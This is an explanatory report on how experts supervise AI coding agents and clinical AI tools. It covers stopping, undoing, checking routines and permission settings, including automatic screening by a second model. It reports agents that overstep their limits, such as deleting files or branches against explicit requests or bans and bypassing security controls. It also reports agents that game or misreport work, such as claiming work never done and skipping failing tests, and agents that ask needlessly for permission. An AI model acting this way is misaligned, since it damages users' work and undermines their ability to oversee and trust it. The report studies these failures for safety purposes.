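| **Unclear enforcement:** the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules for a folder applied to some of the agent's edits there and not to others |
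| **Soft instruction treated as hard:** the user relied on a written request as if the software enforced it | 5 | The user asked to see a list before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
| **Unseen capability:** the user did not know that the product could do something | 5 | The email address the user signed in with ended up in the project's saved history |
| **Broken hard control:** the user understood the control correctly, and it failed | 3 | The product listed a ban on deleting branches, which are separate lines of work on the code, and the agent deleted one twice |

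Yan concludes that making existing controls more reliable would not have prevented most of these failures, because the users' main problem was not being able to see what the controls covered. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on what counts as a broken control. A user whose safety rules did not apply to half of the agent's edits could fairly call those rules broken, even if the program worked as its designers intended. Yan also classed three controls as broken, but the evidence for one of them is a single user's count of 116 runs for a scheduled task that the user had limited to 17.

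In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. Nine users noticed while the agent was acting, and five noticed afterwards but before the action had any further effects. Nobody reported noticing before the action began, but Yan included only episodes with real consequences, and a user who spots a dangerous command in time has little reason to file a report.

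The numbers describe only these 30 episodes and cannot be used to estimate failure rates or compare the products. Yan chose cases because they were well documented, classified all of them alone and did not do a planned consistency check. The last batch of reports Yan read still contained new kinds of technical fault, so the 30 episodes do not cover everything that can go wrong.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed safety failures from GitHub reports and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks, which suggests that such failures do not depend on unusual or hostile use. It also describes how agents tend to favor the appearance of success over correct work, so an agent's own account of an incident is a poor guide to the damage.

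### When stopping does not settle anything

Users who tried to intervene fully contained the problem in 6 of Yan's 30 episodes, partly contained it in 8, and failed to contain it in 8. In 5 episodes the user did not try to intervene, and in 3 the outcome is unknown.

One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but ran a command to reverse its changes, without checking whether the files also held unsaved work. The model has to interpret a typed stop like any other message, and here the agent apparently took it as a request to undo its edits. A control that halted the program would have left the unwanted edits in place, but the user could have looked at the files before anything was reversed.

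In another episode, a process got stuck while shortening a long conversation. The user stopped it, but the next message started it again because the condition that triggered it had not changed.

In a third product version, a false error message led to duplicate work. One part of the software reported that a change had failed when another part had already completed it. The user could not tell from the screen that the first attempt had succeeded, and naturally tried again.

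An expert therefore needs to know whether the agent is still running, which of its actions have finished, which are half done, and whether any scheduled task is due to start again. Until she knows this, she cannot safely repeat or reverse the work.

### What an undo brings back

Undo commands vary in how much they cover. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent called OpenDev that logs the files it creates, changes or deletes with its own tools. A user can reverse the most recent of these operations with one command. The log holds at most 50 operations and omits changes made by other means, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot of the project's files at every step that modifies them.

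Restoring every file may not return the machine to its earlier state. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that agents also install software, fill databases, change configurations and start services. Version control, which programmers use to save successive versions of their code, does not record most of these changes. Suppose an agent renames a column in a database and updates the program to match. If the developer restores only the program, it will look for a column that no longer exists, causing a fault that neither version had before.

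| What the user restores from | What comes back | What may stay changed |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the agent's file edits | Files it edited with its own tools | Files it changed by running commands |
| Version control | Saved versions of the code | Unsaved work, databases, installed software |
| A snapshot of the whole machine | Files, software, services and local data | Sent emails, payments, other people's systems |

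A more complete restoration can also erase more good work. If the developer spent an hour on other improvements after the agent's mistake, restoring a snapshot from before the mistake will remove those too. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tests for this separately by checking whether a rollback preserves later changes to a file. It classifies an action as hard to recover if reversing it requires a person, an outside process or unlimited effort.

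The user also has to know when the damage began. In one of Yan's episodes, an agent's edit put an invisible character into a text file. The user saved the file to version control and backed it up, but noticed the problem only days later. Restoring the backup brought the corruption back, because the backup was made after the bad edit.

Some effects of an agent's actions cannot be reversed from any copy the user keeps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. They conclude that simply adding an undo to the interface afterwards does not work if the action has destroyed what the reversal would need.

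Damage caused by agents that work from a terminal seems more likely to reach systems outside the project. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, it did so in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents in code editors. Terminal agents often have broader jobs, such as publishing a website, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than from how people direct the agent. Five of the 11 episodes with hard-to-reverse damage involved outside systems.

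Recovery took a moderate amount of work in 11 of Yan's reports, a high amount in 5, an extreme amount in 2 and a low amount in 1. The other 11 reports did not describe the work involved, and many ended as soon as the user had found a workaround.

### A resumed task with two histories

Recovery can go wrong even when the work is safe. Several users of the Codex desktop app reported that when they resumed an interrupted task, the screen jumped back to an earlier point in the conversation. The record of the agent's later work was still on disk, but the screen did not show it.

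If the screen shows only the first 25 of an agent's 40 steps, the user might think that the last 15 were lost and ask the agent to do them again. If those steps were already complete, repeating a test would do no harm, but sending an invoice or adding records to a database twice might. If she instead assumes that all 40 steps are complete and is wrong, she will build on work that was never done.

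She cannot use the screen to decide which explanation is right, because she has reason to doubt what it shows. She has to check evidence that does not depend on it, such as the files themselves, the transcript on the disk or the outside systems that the task was supposed to change. An Allegheny call worker who opened a family's file to check a score was doing much the same thing.

Codex's source code is public, so Yan could trace the cause. When Codex reopened a task, it read back through the saved records and skipped any it could not interpret. One record gave a usage figure as 82.0 where the program expected a whole number. After skipping that record, the program gave a new record a number that was already in use, and the displayed history stopped advancing. One of the reports describes a test of the relevant code with a whole number and with a decimal, and only the decimal caused the fault.

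A member of the project's team pointed to a correction, which the project adopted on 2 September 2026. It prevents new cases but does not repair histories that are already stuck. The product offered no way to repair them, so affected users had to edit the saved files by hand. Most people outside software, such as nurses or transport planners, could not do that and would have to wait for technical help with a similar fault.

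An AI agent wrote the report with the best technical evidence, so Yan uses it to explain the fault, not to describe what the agent's user was thinking. In another episode, which shows a person's decision more clearly, a Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown and finished the work. Two restarts later, the newer conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it, because continuing might have repeated actions that had already had real effects.

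### Three design requirements that nobody has tested

Yan draws three requirements for the design of agents from these episodes and presents them as proposals to test.

When a user hands over a task, the interface should show her which part of the software enforces each limit on the agent's permissions, which actions the limit covers, how long it lasts and what could switch it off. The user with safety rules for one folder would then have known that some edits fell outside them. This information would also help users decide which actions an agent should ask about first. A long list might not help much, however, because people who want to start a task may not read it.

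The interface should also show the result of stopping an agent. Yan recommends that the agent confirm the stop, separate the actions it completed from those it cancelled, and mark changes so that a retry cannot duplicate them. With that information, the user who saw a false error message would have learned that the change had already gone through. For a repeating task, the interface should show how many times the task has run and when it will end.

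Before a user resumes a task, the product should show which state it will restore and what it will run again. It should also treat the conversation, the files and any outside systems separately, because restoring one does not restore the others. In the case of the jumping history, this would have helped only if the product had compared the display with the saved transcript, because a message based on the same faulty reading would have described the wrong state.

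The closest thing to a test comes from TaskVM, a different prototype described in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026). TaskVM operates ordinary applications on a user's behalf. It shows what the agent is supposed to change, what it must leave alone and what the applications currently display. It labels each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a further action can offset it, as a cancellation offsets a mistaken invitation. Before a rollback, it previews which steps it can restore.

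Thirty-seven people compared TaskVM with a chat-style agent. The researchers replayed the same recorded actions in both, so the agent performed equally well each time. Participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. But because the experiment held the results constant, it could not show whether they would recover more work with TaskVM. The participants were ordinary users, not experts in the tasks or in agents.

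Automated trials give some evidence of what TaskVM can actually do. It obeyed pause and stop commands in all 36 trials. After a user pauses it and changes the task, it discards any action the agent had proposed under the old instructions, but it cannot take back actions it has already carried out. It restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it, while two simpler agents without a restore command did so in none of their 8 trials. Checking its own work slowed TaskVM down, and it took about 2.2 times as long as the simplest agent.

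The rollback succeeded in 4 of 6 trials, which is a clear improvement on none, but it failed in the other two. Users who trust it more because of its display could be unprepared for those failures.

To test Yan's proposals directly, researchers could give developers a half-finished task in which an agent has made changes known to the researchers, some of them outside the project's files. Every developer would stop the agent. Half would then see a list of completed, cancelled and pending actions, and the rest would see the usual screen. The researchers could record how many changes each developer found, how long she took to restore the project, and whether she repeated anything that had already succeeded.

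## New checking routines and divisions of work

After repairing an agent's mistake, a developer may start to check every change it makes to a database but only skim its changes to a web page. Professionals in other fields make similar adjustments once they know where a system fails. They may judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, check only certain kinds of output, divide cases between themselves and the system, or have a colleague interpret the system for everyone else.

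All of these routines take time, often from someone other than the person who benefits. At Duke University Hospital, nurses read charts and made phone calls so that emergency doctors would not face a stream of automatic alerts. The routines also help only if they can expose the error. In an experiment published in October 2026, 11 professionals produced analyses with the same basic flaw, and none noticed it.

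### When a check is worth its cost

A check saves time on average if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check

The loss here is the extra time it takes to fix an error discovered later. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error, a check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error leads to 60 minutes of rework. The check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes per output, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes five. If the expert sees several errors and raises her estimate of the error rate to 12%, the saving rises to almost 5.8 minutes and the five-minute check becomes worthwhile too.

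Checks can also do harm, because people sometimes "correct" a right answer. If the expert did this to 2% of the right outputs and lost an hour each time, she would lose another 1.1 minutes per output on average, and the two-minute check would no longer save time overall.

People often object that checking uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with an agent, and the error rate and rework are the same.

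| | Work | Check | Average rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 min | – | – | 40 min |
| Agent, no check | 10 min | – | 3 min | 13 min |
| Agent, two-minute check | 10 min | 2 min | 0.6 min | 12.6 min |
| Agent, five-minute check | 10 min | 5 min | 0.6 min | 15.6 min |

Even the five-minute check, which takes more time than it saves, leaves most of the benefit of using the agent. The objection is valid when the only reliable check is to redo the task.

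### Rare errors and fading attention

The rule is harder to apply to rare, severe errors. Suppose one output in 1,000 corrupts a company's customer records, which take 200 hours to repair. A check that finds 80% of these errors saves an average of 9.6 minutes per output, so it is worth doing even if it takes five minutes. But someone who handles 20 outputs a week would see such an error only about once a year. She has a 74% chance of seeing none in her first 300 outputs, and by then she may well think the check is a waste of time.

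Her attention will probably also fade, as Bainbridge warned. If her chance of finding the error falls from 80% to 30%, the check saves only 3.6 minutes, which is less time than it takes. The possible loss is as large as before, so she should still check, but in a way that depends less on attention, such as using a program that compares the records before and after each change. Her employer could also plant a few harmless errors to measure how many she still finds.

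A firm that could not survive losing its records, or a nurse whose patient could die, has reason to check more often than the rule suggests, because averages are a poor guide when a single loss would be unbearable.

### Judging the case first

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. They began fieldwork in January 2019 and observed more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months. The radiologists used AI to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer, or estimate the maturity of children's bones. In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own judgment before considering the AI's result.

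The AI's results differed from the radiologists' judgments in most of the cases the researchers observed, and they came without explanations. One breast radiologist could not tell why the software had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical to her.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses. When the software marked an unexpected spot, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring layers of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One doctor examined three spots he had not noted himself, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation".

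The breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per case. They usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. The bone specialists had only a single X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images to judge each child by, so when the AI disagreed, they looked at the same pictures again and rarely changed their minds.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that interrogation depends on whether the tool reduces doctors' uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much their other equipment lets them see. The departments differed in all three respects, so the study cannot separate the effects of these factors.

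The radiologists did the extra work themselves, and the AI added time even to simple cases. They had already read the whole scan, so the tool could not save them any reading. Only better diagnoses could justify the extra time, and the researchers did not have the long-term patient outcomes needed to tell whether diagnoses had improved. The lung radiologists clearly valued the tool. When the software broke down one afternoon, one of them set a case aside to wait for the result and was reluctant to finish without it.

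### Evidence on the order of judgment

An expert who judges a case before seeing the AI's advice forms her own answer without its influence, but newer experiments suggest that this order can also reduce what she gains from good advice. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, November 2025) reports four studies in which medical professionals and trainees diagnosed real past cases in a laboratory. Two of the studies directly compared judging first with seeing the AI's advice first.

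Fourteen radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They were right in 84% of cases when they saw the AI's answer with the scan, and in 77% when they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. In another study, 44 people read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer from the start were right in 82% of cases, compared with 66% for those who answered first.

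The table also includes an arrangement in which a second doctor settles any disagreement between the first doctor and the AI. Cabitza and colleagues simulated this using the participants' original answers.

| Share of correct diagnoses | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI's answer shown from the start | 84% | 82% | – | – |
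| Participant answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second doctor settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

People did better when they saw the AI's answer from the start. Simple deference cannot explain this, because they were more accurate than the AI itself. The radiologists who answered first gained only one percentage point from the AI's advice, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. But the orthopaedists who read spine X-rays gained nine points from the same routine, so committing to a first answer does not always stop people from using good advice.

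These results are a reason not to make everyone judge first. However, they combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show which order would protect patients better if the system developed a fault. Judging first also lets an employer see where experts and the system disagree, and it may help experts stay in practice. Cabitza and colleagues rate the risk of losing skills as lower with this routine, but they did not measure skills over time.

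### Checking only certain outputs

An expert who knows which outputs tend to be wrong can save time by checking only those. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 outputs involve an old database and have a 17% error rate, while the other 80 have a 2% error rate. The overall rate is still 5%. With the same 80% detection rate and 60 minutes of rework saved per error caught, checking all 100 outputs for five minutes each takes 500 minutes and saves 240. Checking only the 20 database outputs takes 100 minutes and saves about 163.

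This works only if the expert knows where the errors occur and which checks would reveal them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people can miss a basic flaw in finished work. In the study, 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company had 30 minutes to complete a data-analysis task with a coding agent.

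The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it built the substitute from the same information it used to make predictions. An agent might, for example, label people who work late as likely to leave and then find that working late predicts leaving. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate and still be useless for predicting who will leave.

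Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants noticed it, although four were among those with the most data-science expertise. Two participants tried to read the agent's output carefully but still scored only 38% for the validity of their analysis. Two others asked agents to review the work and completed everything the task required, but they also missed the flaw.

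Participants then looked for errors in another analysis without using AI. More than half noticed most of the errors that were plain from the text, but almost nobody found errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence. For example, nobody objected when the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

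A check's chance of finding an error therefore depends on what the person compares. To catch the circular model, she could list the data used to construct the label and the data used to make predictions, and look for overlap. This might take only a few minutes, but she has to know that the problem exists. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

### Sorting cases between person and system

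Some employers may be able to sort cases before anyone starts work on them. The car-parts chain, for example, could let its buyers adjust forecasts only for new products, where their changes had improved accuracy, and leave the rest to the algorithm.

A system can also sort cases by giving no result for some of them. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 11 clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and Google's software checked the photographs for retinal damage. To avoid unreliable results, the software rejected photographs that did not meet its quality standard, including 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months.

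Many clinics lacked a dark room for taking good photographs. Nurses could sometimes read a blurred image that the software had rejected, but under the original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses had to retake photographs and explain the referrals, and some discouraged patients from joining the study because of the possible journey. The researchers then changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients the journey but gave specialists more work.

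The software's caution probably prevented some wrong diagnoses, but its accuracy on the images it accepted would not reflect the extra work created by the images it rejected. An employer should also count how many cases the software passes to people and how long those cases take.

The arrangement with a second doctor that Cabitza and colleagues simulated sorts cases by disagreement. The first doctor's answer stands if it matches the AI's. Otherwise a second doctor, who does not see the first answer, decides the case. If H is the doctors' accuracy, A is the AI's accuracy, and their errors are independent, the expected accuracy is

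H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one is right and the second doctor agrees with the correct one. For the knee scans, this gives 0.61 + 0.15 + 0.12, or about 87%, which matches the simulation. For the ECGs, the arrangement did worse than the AI alone, because a second reader who is right only 54% of the time cannot reliably settle disagreements.

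In the knee study, the doctors and the AI agreed on 68% of scans, so 100 scans would require 132 human readings, compared with 200 if every scan were read twice. However, nobody rechecks a scan when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, which would happen in about 5 of 100 scans if their errors were independent. Doctors might also behave differently in a real hospital if they knew they were seeing only disputed cases.

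Giving some cases to the AI alone would save more human work. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and humans in a July 2025 editorial, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a version in which AI may handle routine cases alone while radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones. This proposal still needs testing in hospitals.

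Deciding which cases are routine is the hard part. The Ohio nursing experiment suggested that a person's sense of difficulty may be a poor guide. Radiologists who see only difficult cases would also lose the ordinary cases that keep them in practice.

### Adding someone who interprets the system

An earlier warning system at Duke University Hospital produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). For a newer system, Sepsis Watch, the hospital put nurses between the software and the emergency doctors.

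Every hour, Sepsis Watch estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the results on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about every patient who is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis. The doctor decides the diagnosis and treatment, and the nurse then checks that the necessary steps happen.

Only about 20% of the high-risk warnings were correct at the threshold the hospital chose, so nurses could expect to investigate about five for each true case. They also began reading the patient's chart before phoning the doctor, a step the designers had not planned, so that they could describe the whole case and answer questions. Sendak and colleagues found that staff may have trusted the model too much early on but adjusted over time.

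Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors between January and April 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Nurses sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with another emergency. They also tended to delay a call until the chart had more information, which could use up some of the time gained by an early warning.

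Doctors received phone calls instead of pop-ups, but the calls still interrupted them. One doctor said that every order for a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, led to a call about an hour later. The doctor had already been thinking about infection when ordering the test, so the call added little. Doctors also never saw the software's display, which made it harder to learn where the software failed. Several asked for feedback on cases that the software had caught and they had missed.

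*Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's report on Sepsis Watch, describes how nurses not only passed on a score but also managed the hierarchy between the professions and chose how to present the risk to doctors. The nurses also drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that organisations often overlook and undervalue it.

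Duke paid for part of the effort by training nurses one to one during the first two weeks and creating a full-time post to work with clinical staff and the departments involved. Counting only the doctors' time would still greatly understate the effort required. Any estimate for the checking rule has to include the nurse's time on the chart, the doctor's time on the phone and any delay to other patients.

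These studies explain how the arrangement became workable, but they do not show whether it improved patients' health. None of them compared the nurses' calls with pop-ups in a randomised trial. Sendak and colleagues helped develop the system, and so did 4 of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed.

### Finishing the task or understanding it

In the hospital and clinic studies from 2018 and 2019, the software produced a score, a mark or a short result. Agents now deliver whole pieces of work, which can take much longer to check. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the people who understood their analysis best had usually finished less of it.

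After the task, the researchers asked participants what model they had built, what data it used and whether it had the circular flaw. The seven people who understood the most had completed an average of 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood the least. Their work also scored higher for validity (62% compared with 51%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

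One designer finished all the work but could not answer any of the questions about it. A data scientist who answered every question had completed only an eighth of the work. Expertise did not guarantee understanding, as three of the eight participants with the most relevant skills scored zero on these questions, including one who gave the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it.

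The time limit probably made this trade-off look harsher than it would be in many jobs. The company had originally given applicants several days for the task, and people who spent the first half-hour exploring the data might have caught up later. Participants also chose how to work, so the study cannot show that delegating more caused them to understand less. Some may have delegated because they did not understand the subject to begin with.

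An expert may be right to put finishing a task ahead of understanding it if nobody will revisit the work and errors would do little harm. Understanding matters more when she will have to maintain the work. For example, if she spends 20 minutes learning how an analysis works, her chance of catching an error in each later output might rise from 20% to 80%. If 5% of outputs contain an error and each missed error takes 60 minutes to rework, she saves an average of 1.8 minutes per output and recovers the 20 minutes by the twelfth output.

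Working in small steps may reduce the trade-off. One participant said that large amounts of code were hard to understand and fix, so she asked the agent for one step at a time. Ma and colleagues recommend smaller increments and required pauses for review, but did not test whether either improves the results.

Employers should not rely on people's accounts of how closely they supervise an agent. Of the 12 participants with less data-science expertise, 7 were less involved in the task than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. Ma and colleagues suggest asking people to explain and defend their work. In this experiment, asking where the label came from could have exposed a flaw that was not visible in the finished analysis.

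## Deciding what an agent may do without asking

A developer who has caught an agent making mistakes can change what it may do without her permission. Making it ask before every action is an unreliable safeguard, because people often fail to refuse dangerous requests. When 1,053 paid testers each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused. Experienced users of one coding agent increasingly let it run and interrupt it when they want to change something. That works if they can still undo what the agent has done by the time they step in.

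### The range of settings

Coding agents let users choose how often an approval prompt appears. In terms of the four stages of automation, the agent carries out the actions under all of the settings below, but the settings differ in how much of the decision-making they leave to the user.

| Setting | When the agent asks | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve every action** | Before each command or edit | Judge every request, often in the middle of other work |
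| **Approve a plan** | Once, before it starts | Foresee problems from a description, and notice if the agent departs from it |
| **Approve risky actions only** | Before actions on a list | Decide in advance which actions are risky |
| **Automatic screening** | When a second model keeps blocking it | Know what the screening tends to miss |
| **Free running** | Never | Watch, notice trouble and interrupt in time |

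A user can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and let it run freely there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

In one experiment, letting users write their own list of risky actions blocked less agent overreach than either having them approve each action or leaving the review to a model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes the experiment, in which people supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarise the results for its 113 participants. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and people explicitly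 approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work an agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

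Anthropic thinks users changed how they supervise the agent. If they had simply come to trust it more, they would probably have interrupted it less. A new user can refuse an action at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt, but a user who has approved everything in advance can only stop an action by interrupting.

The shift toward automatic approval was probably not the only change behind the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. If the interruption rate depended only on the approval setting, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving each action and about 21% when approving automatically, which is a very large difference.

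Automatic approval could look more common among experienced users because of who kept using the agent, even if no individual changed her habits. People whose work suited the agent, or who minded its mistakes least, were more likely to reach 750 sessions. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushed new users towards approving each action. Following the same people over time on similar tasks would help separate these explanations.

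Users interrupt agents for several reasons, not only because they have caught an error. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. That may be sensible if those turns went well, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they did.

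Developers who give an agent more autonomy may not compensate by taking more care elsewhere. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found no link between how much autonomy they gave an agent and whether they used safeguards such as restricting its access. Those who gave more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent asked. They may instead have watched the agent's output more closely. Of all respondents, 57% said they watched it and stepped in when needed, but the survey did not test whether watching replaced careful approval.

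### Delegating again after a failure

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined what people do after a particular failure, which neither of these studies did. They first searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

| Group of failures | Example | Share of reported cases |
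|---|---|---|
| **Stopping and resources** | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| **Following instructions and plans** | It ignores an explicit instruction | 26.8% |
| **Misreporting** | It reports work it never did | 17.3% |
| **Limits of authority** | It deletes files without asking, or asks when it has no need to | 15.7% |
| **Social judgement** | It agrees with a user who is wrong | 6.8% |
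| **Exposing information** | It reveals a customer's details | 2.5% |
| **Gaming the goal** | It skips failing tests so that the rest pass | 1.9% |

The researchers then recruited 73 frequent agent users, 45% of them in software engineering and 32% in research. Each read about five of the 23 failure types and rated how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). People who had experienced a given failure answered about their most recent case, and the others imagined it happening to them.

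Willingness was lowest when an agent bypassed a security control, at 2.14, about 0.9 points below the average for the other types of failure. Mittal and colleagues report no clear difference for any other type, even exposing information, which participants rated almost as serious (4.14 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for bypassing security). Participants rated needless requests for permission among the least serious failures, at 1.93.

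Having lived through a failure made a similar difference to willingness.

| Participant's experience of the failure | Ratings | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | Highest |
| Had not, but could imagine it | 114 | 0.87 points lower |
| Had not, and thought it would not happen in their work | 64 | 0.98 points lower |

Only 5 of the 17 people who rated how they would respond to an AI bypassing security controls had experienced it, so the 2.14 rating is mostly a prediction. But the general difference between ratings of imagined and experienced failures would explain only about 0.2 of the 0.9 points.

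Participants in this study seem more forgiving than those in Dietvorst's experiments, most of whom abandoned a model after watching it make mistakes. This is partly because the study recruited only people who still used agents frequently, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad failure. The cases people remembered may also have been milder than the scenarios others had to imagine. The study is good evidence that many regular users keep delegating after a failure, but it cannot show what share of all users do.

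After an agent fails, users may continue to delegate but change the terms. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes after it exceeded its task and redid the fix by hand. The participant was still somewhat likely to delegate again, but began stating the limits of each task explicitly and checking the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

Among people who had experienced a failure, rewriting their instructions was the most common longer-term change, at 36% of the changes they described. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Instructions are quicker to change than permissions, but 13% of the failures reported on Reddit were cases of ignored instructions.

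### Why approval prompts fail

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. About a third of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and fewer than half said they read requests carefully. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of its 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

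According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the figure does not prove that users approve out of fatigue. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though plans also contain more to disagree with.

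The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence. They worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study and did not know which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. About 17% of testers blocked it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue cannot be the whole problem. Prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic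 approval, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so engineers looking after their own systems might do better. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven kinds of action. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were only slightly less likely to say they often approved at least one kind of action without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others). These figures are self-reported, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar.

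### Automatic screening becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow.

Under this setting, the agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot affect its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval.

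Anthropic tested the screening on the same commands that the testers saw, and it blocked 89.0% of them. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had let through. Requiring approval from both the screening and a tester would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and a model judged the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

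The experiment compares screening with people who mostly click "approve", and a careful expert might do much better than they did. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the screening missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to screening is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

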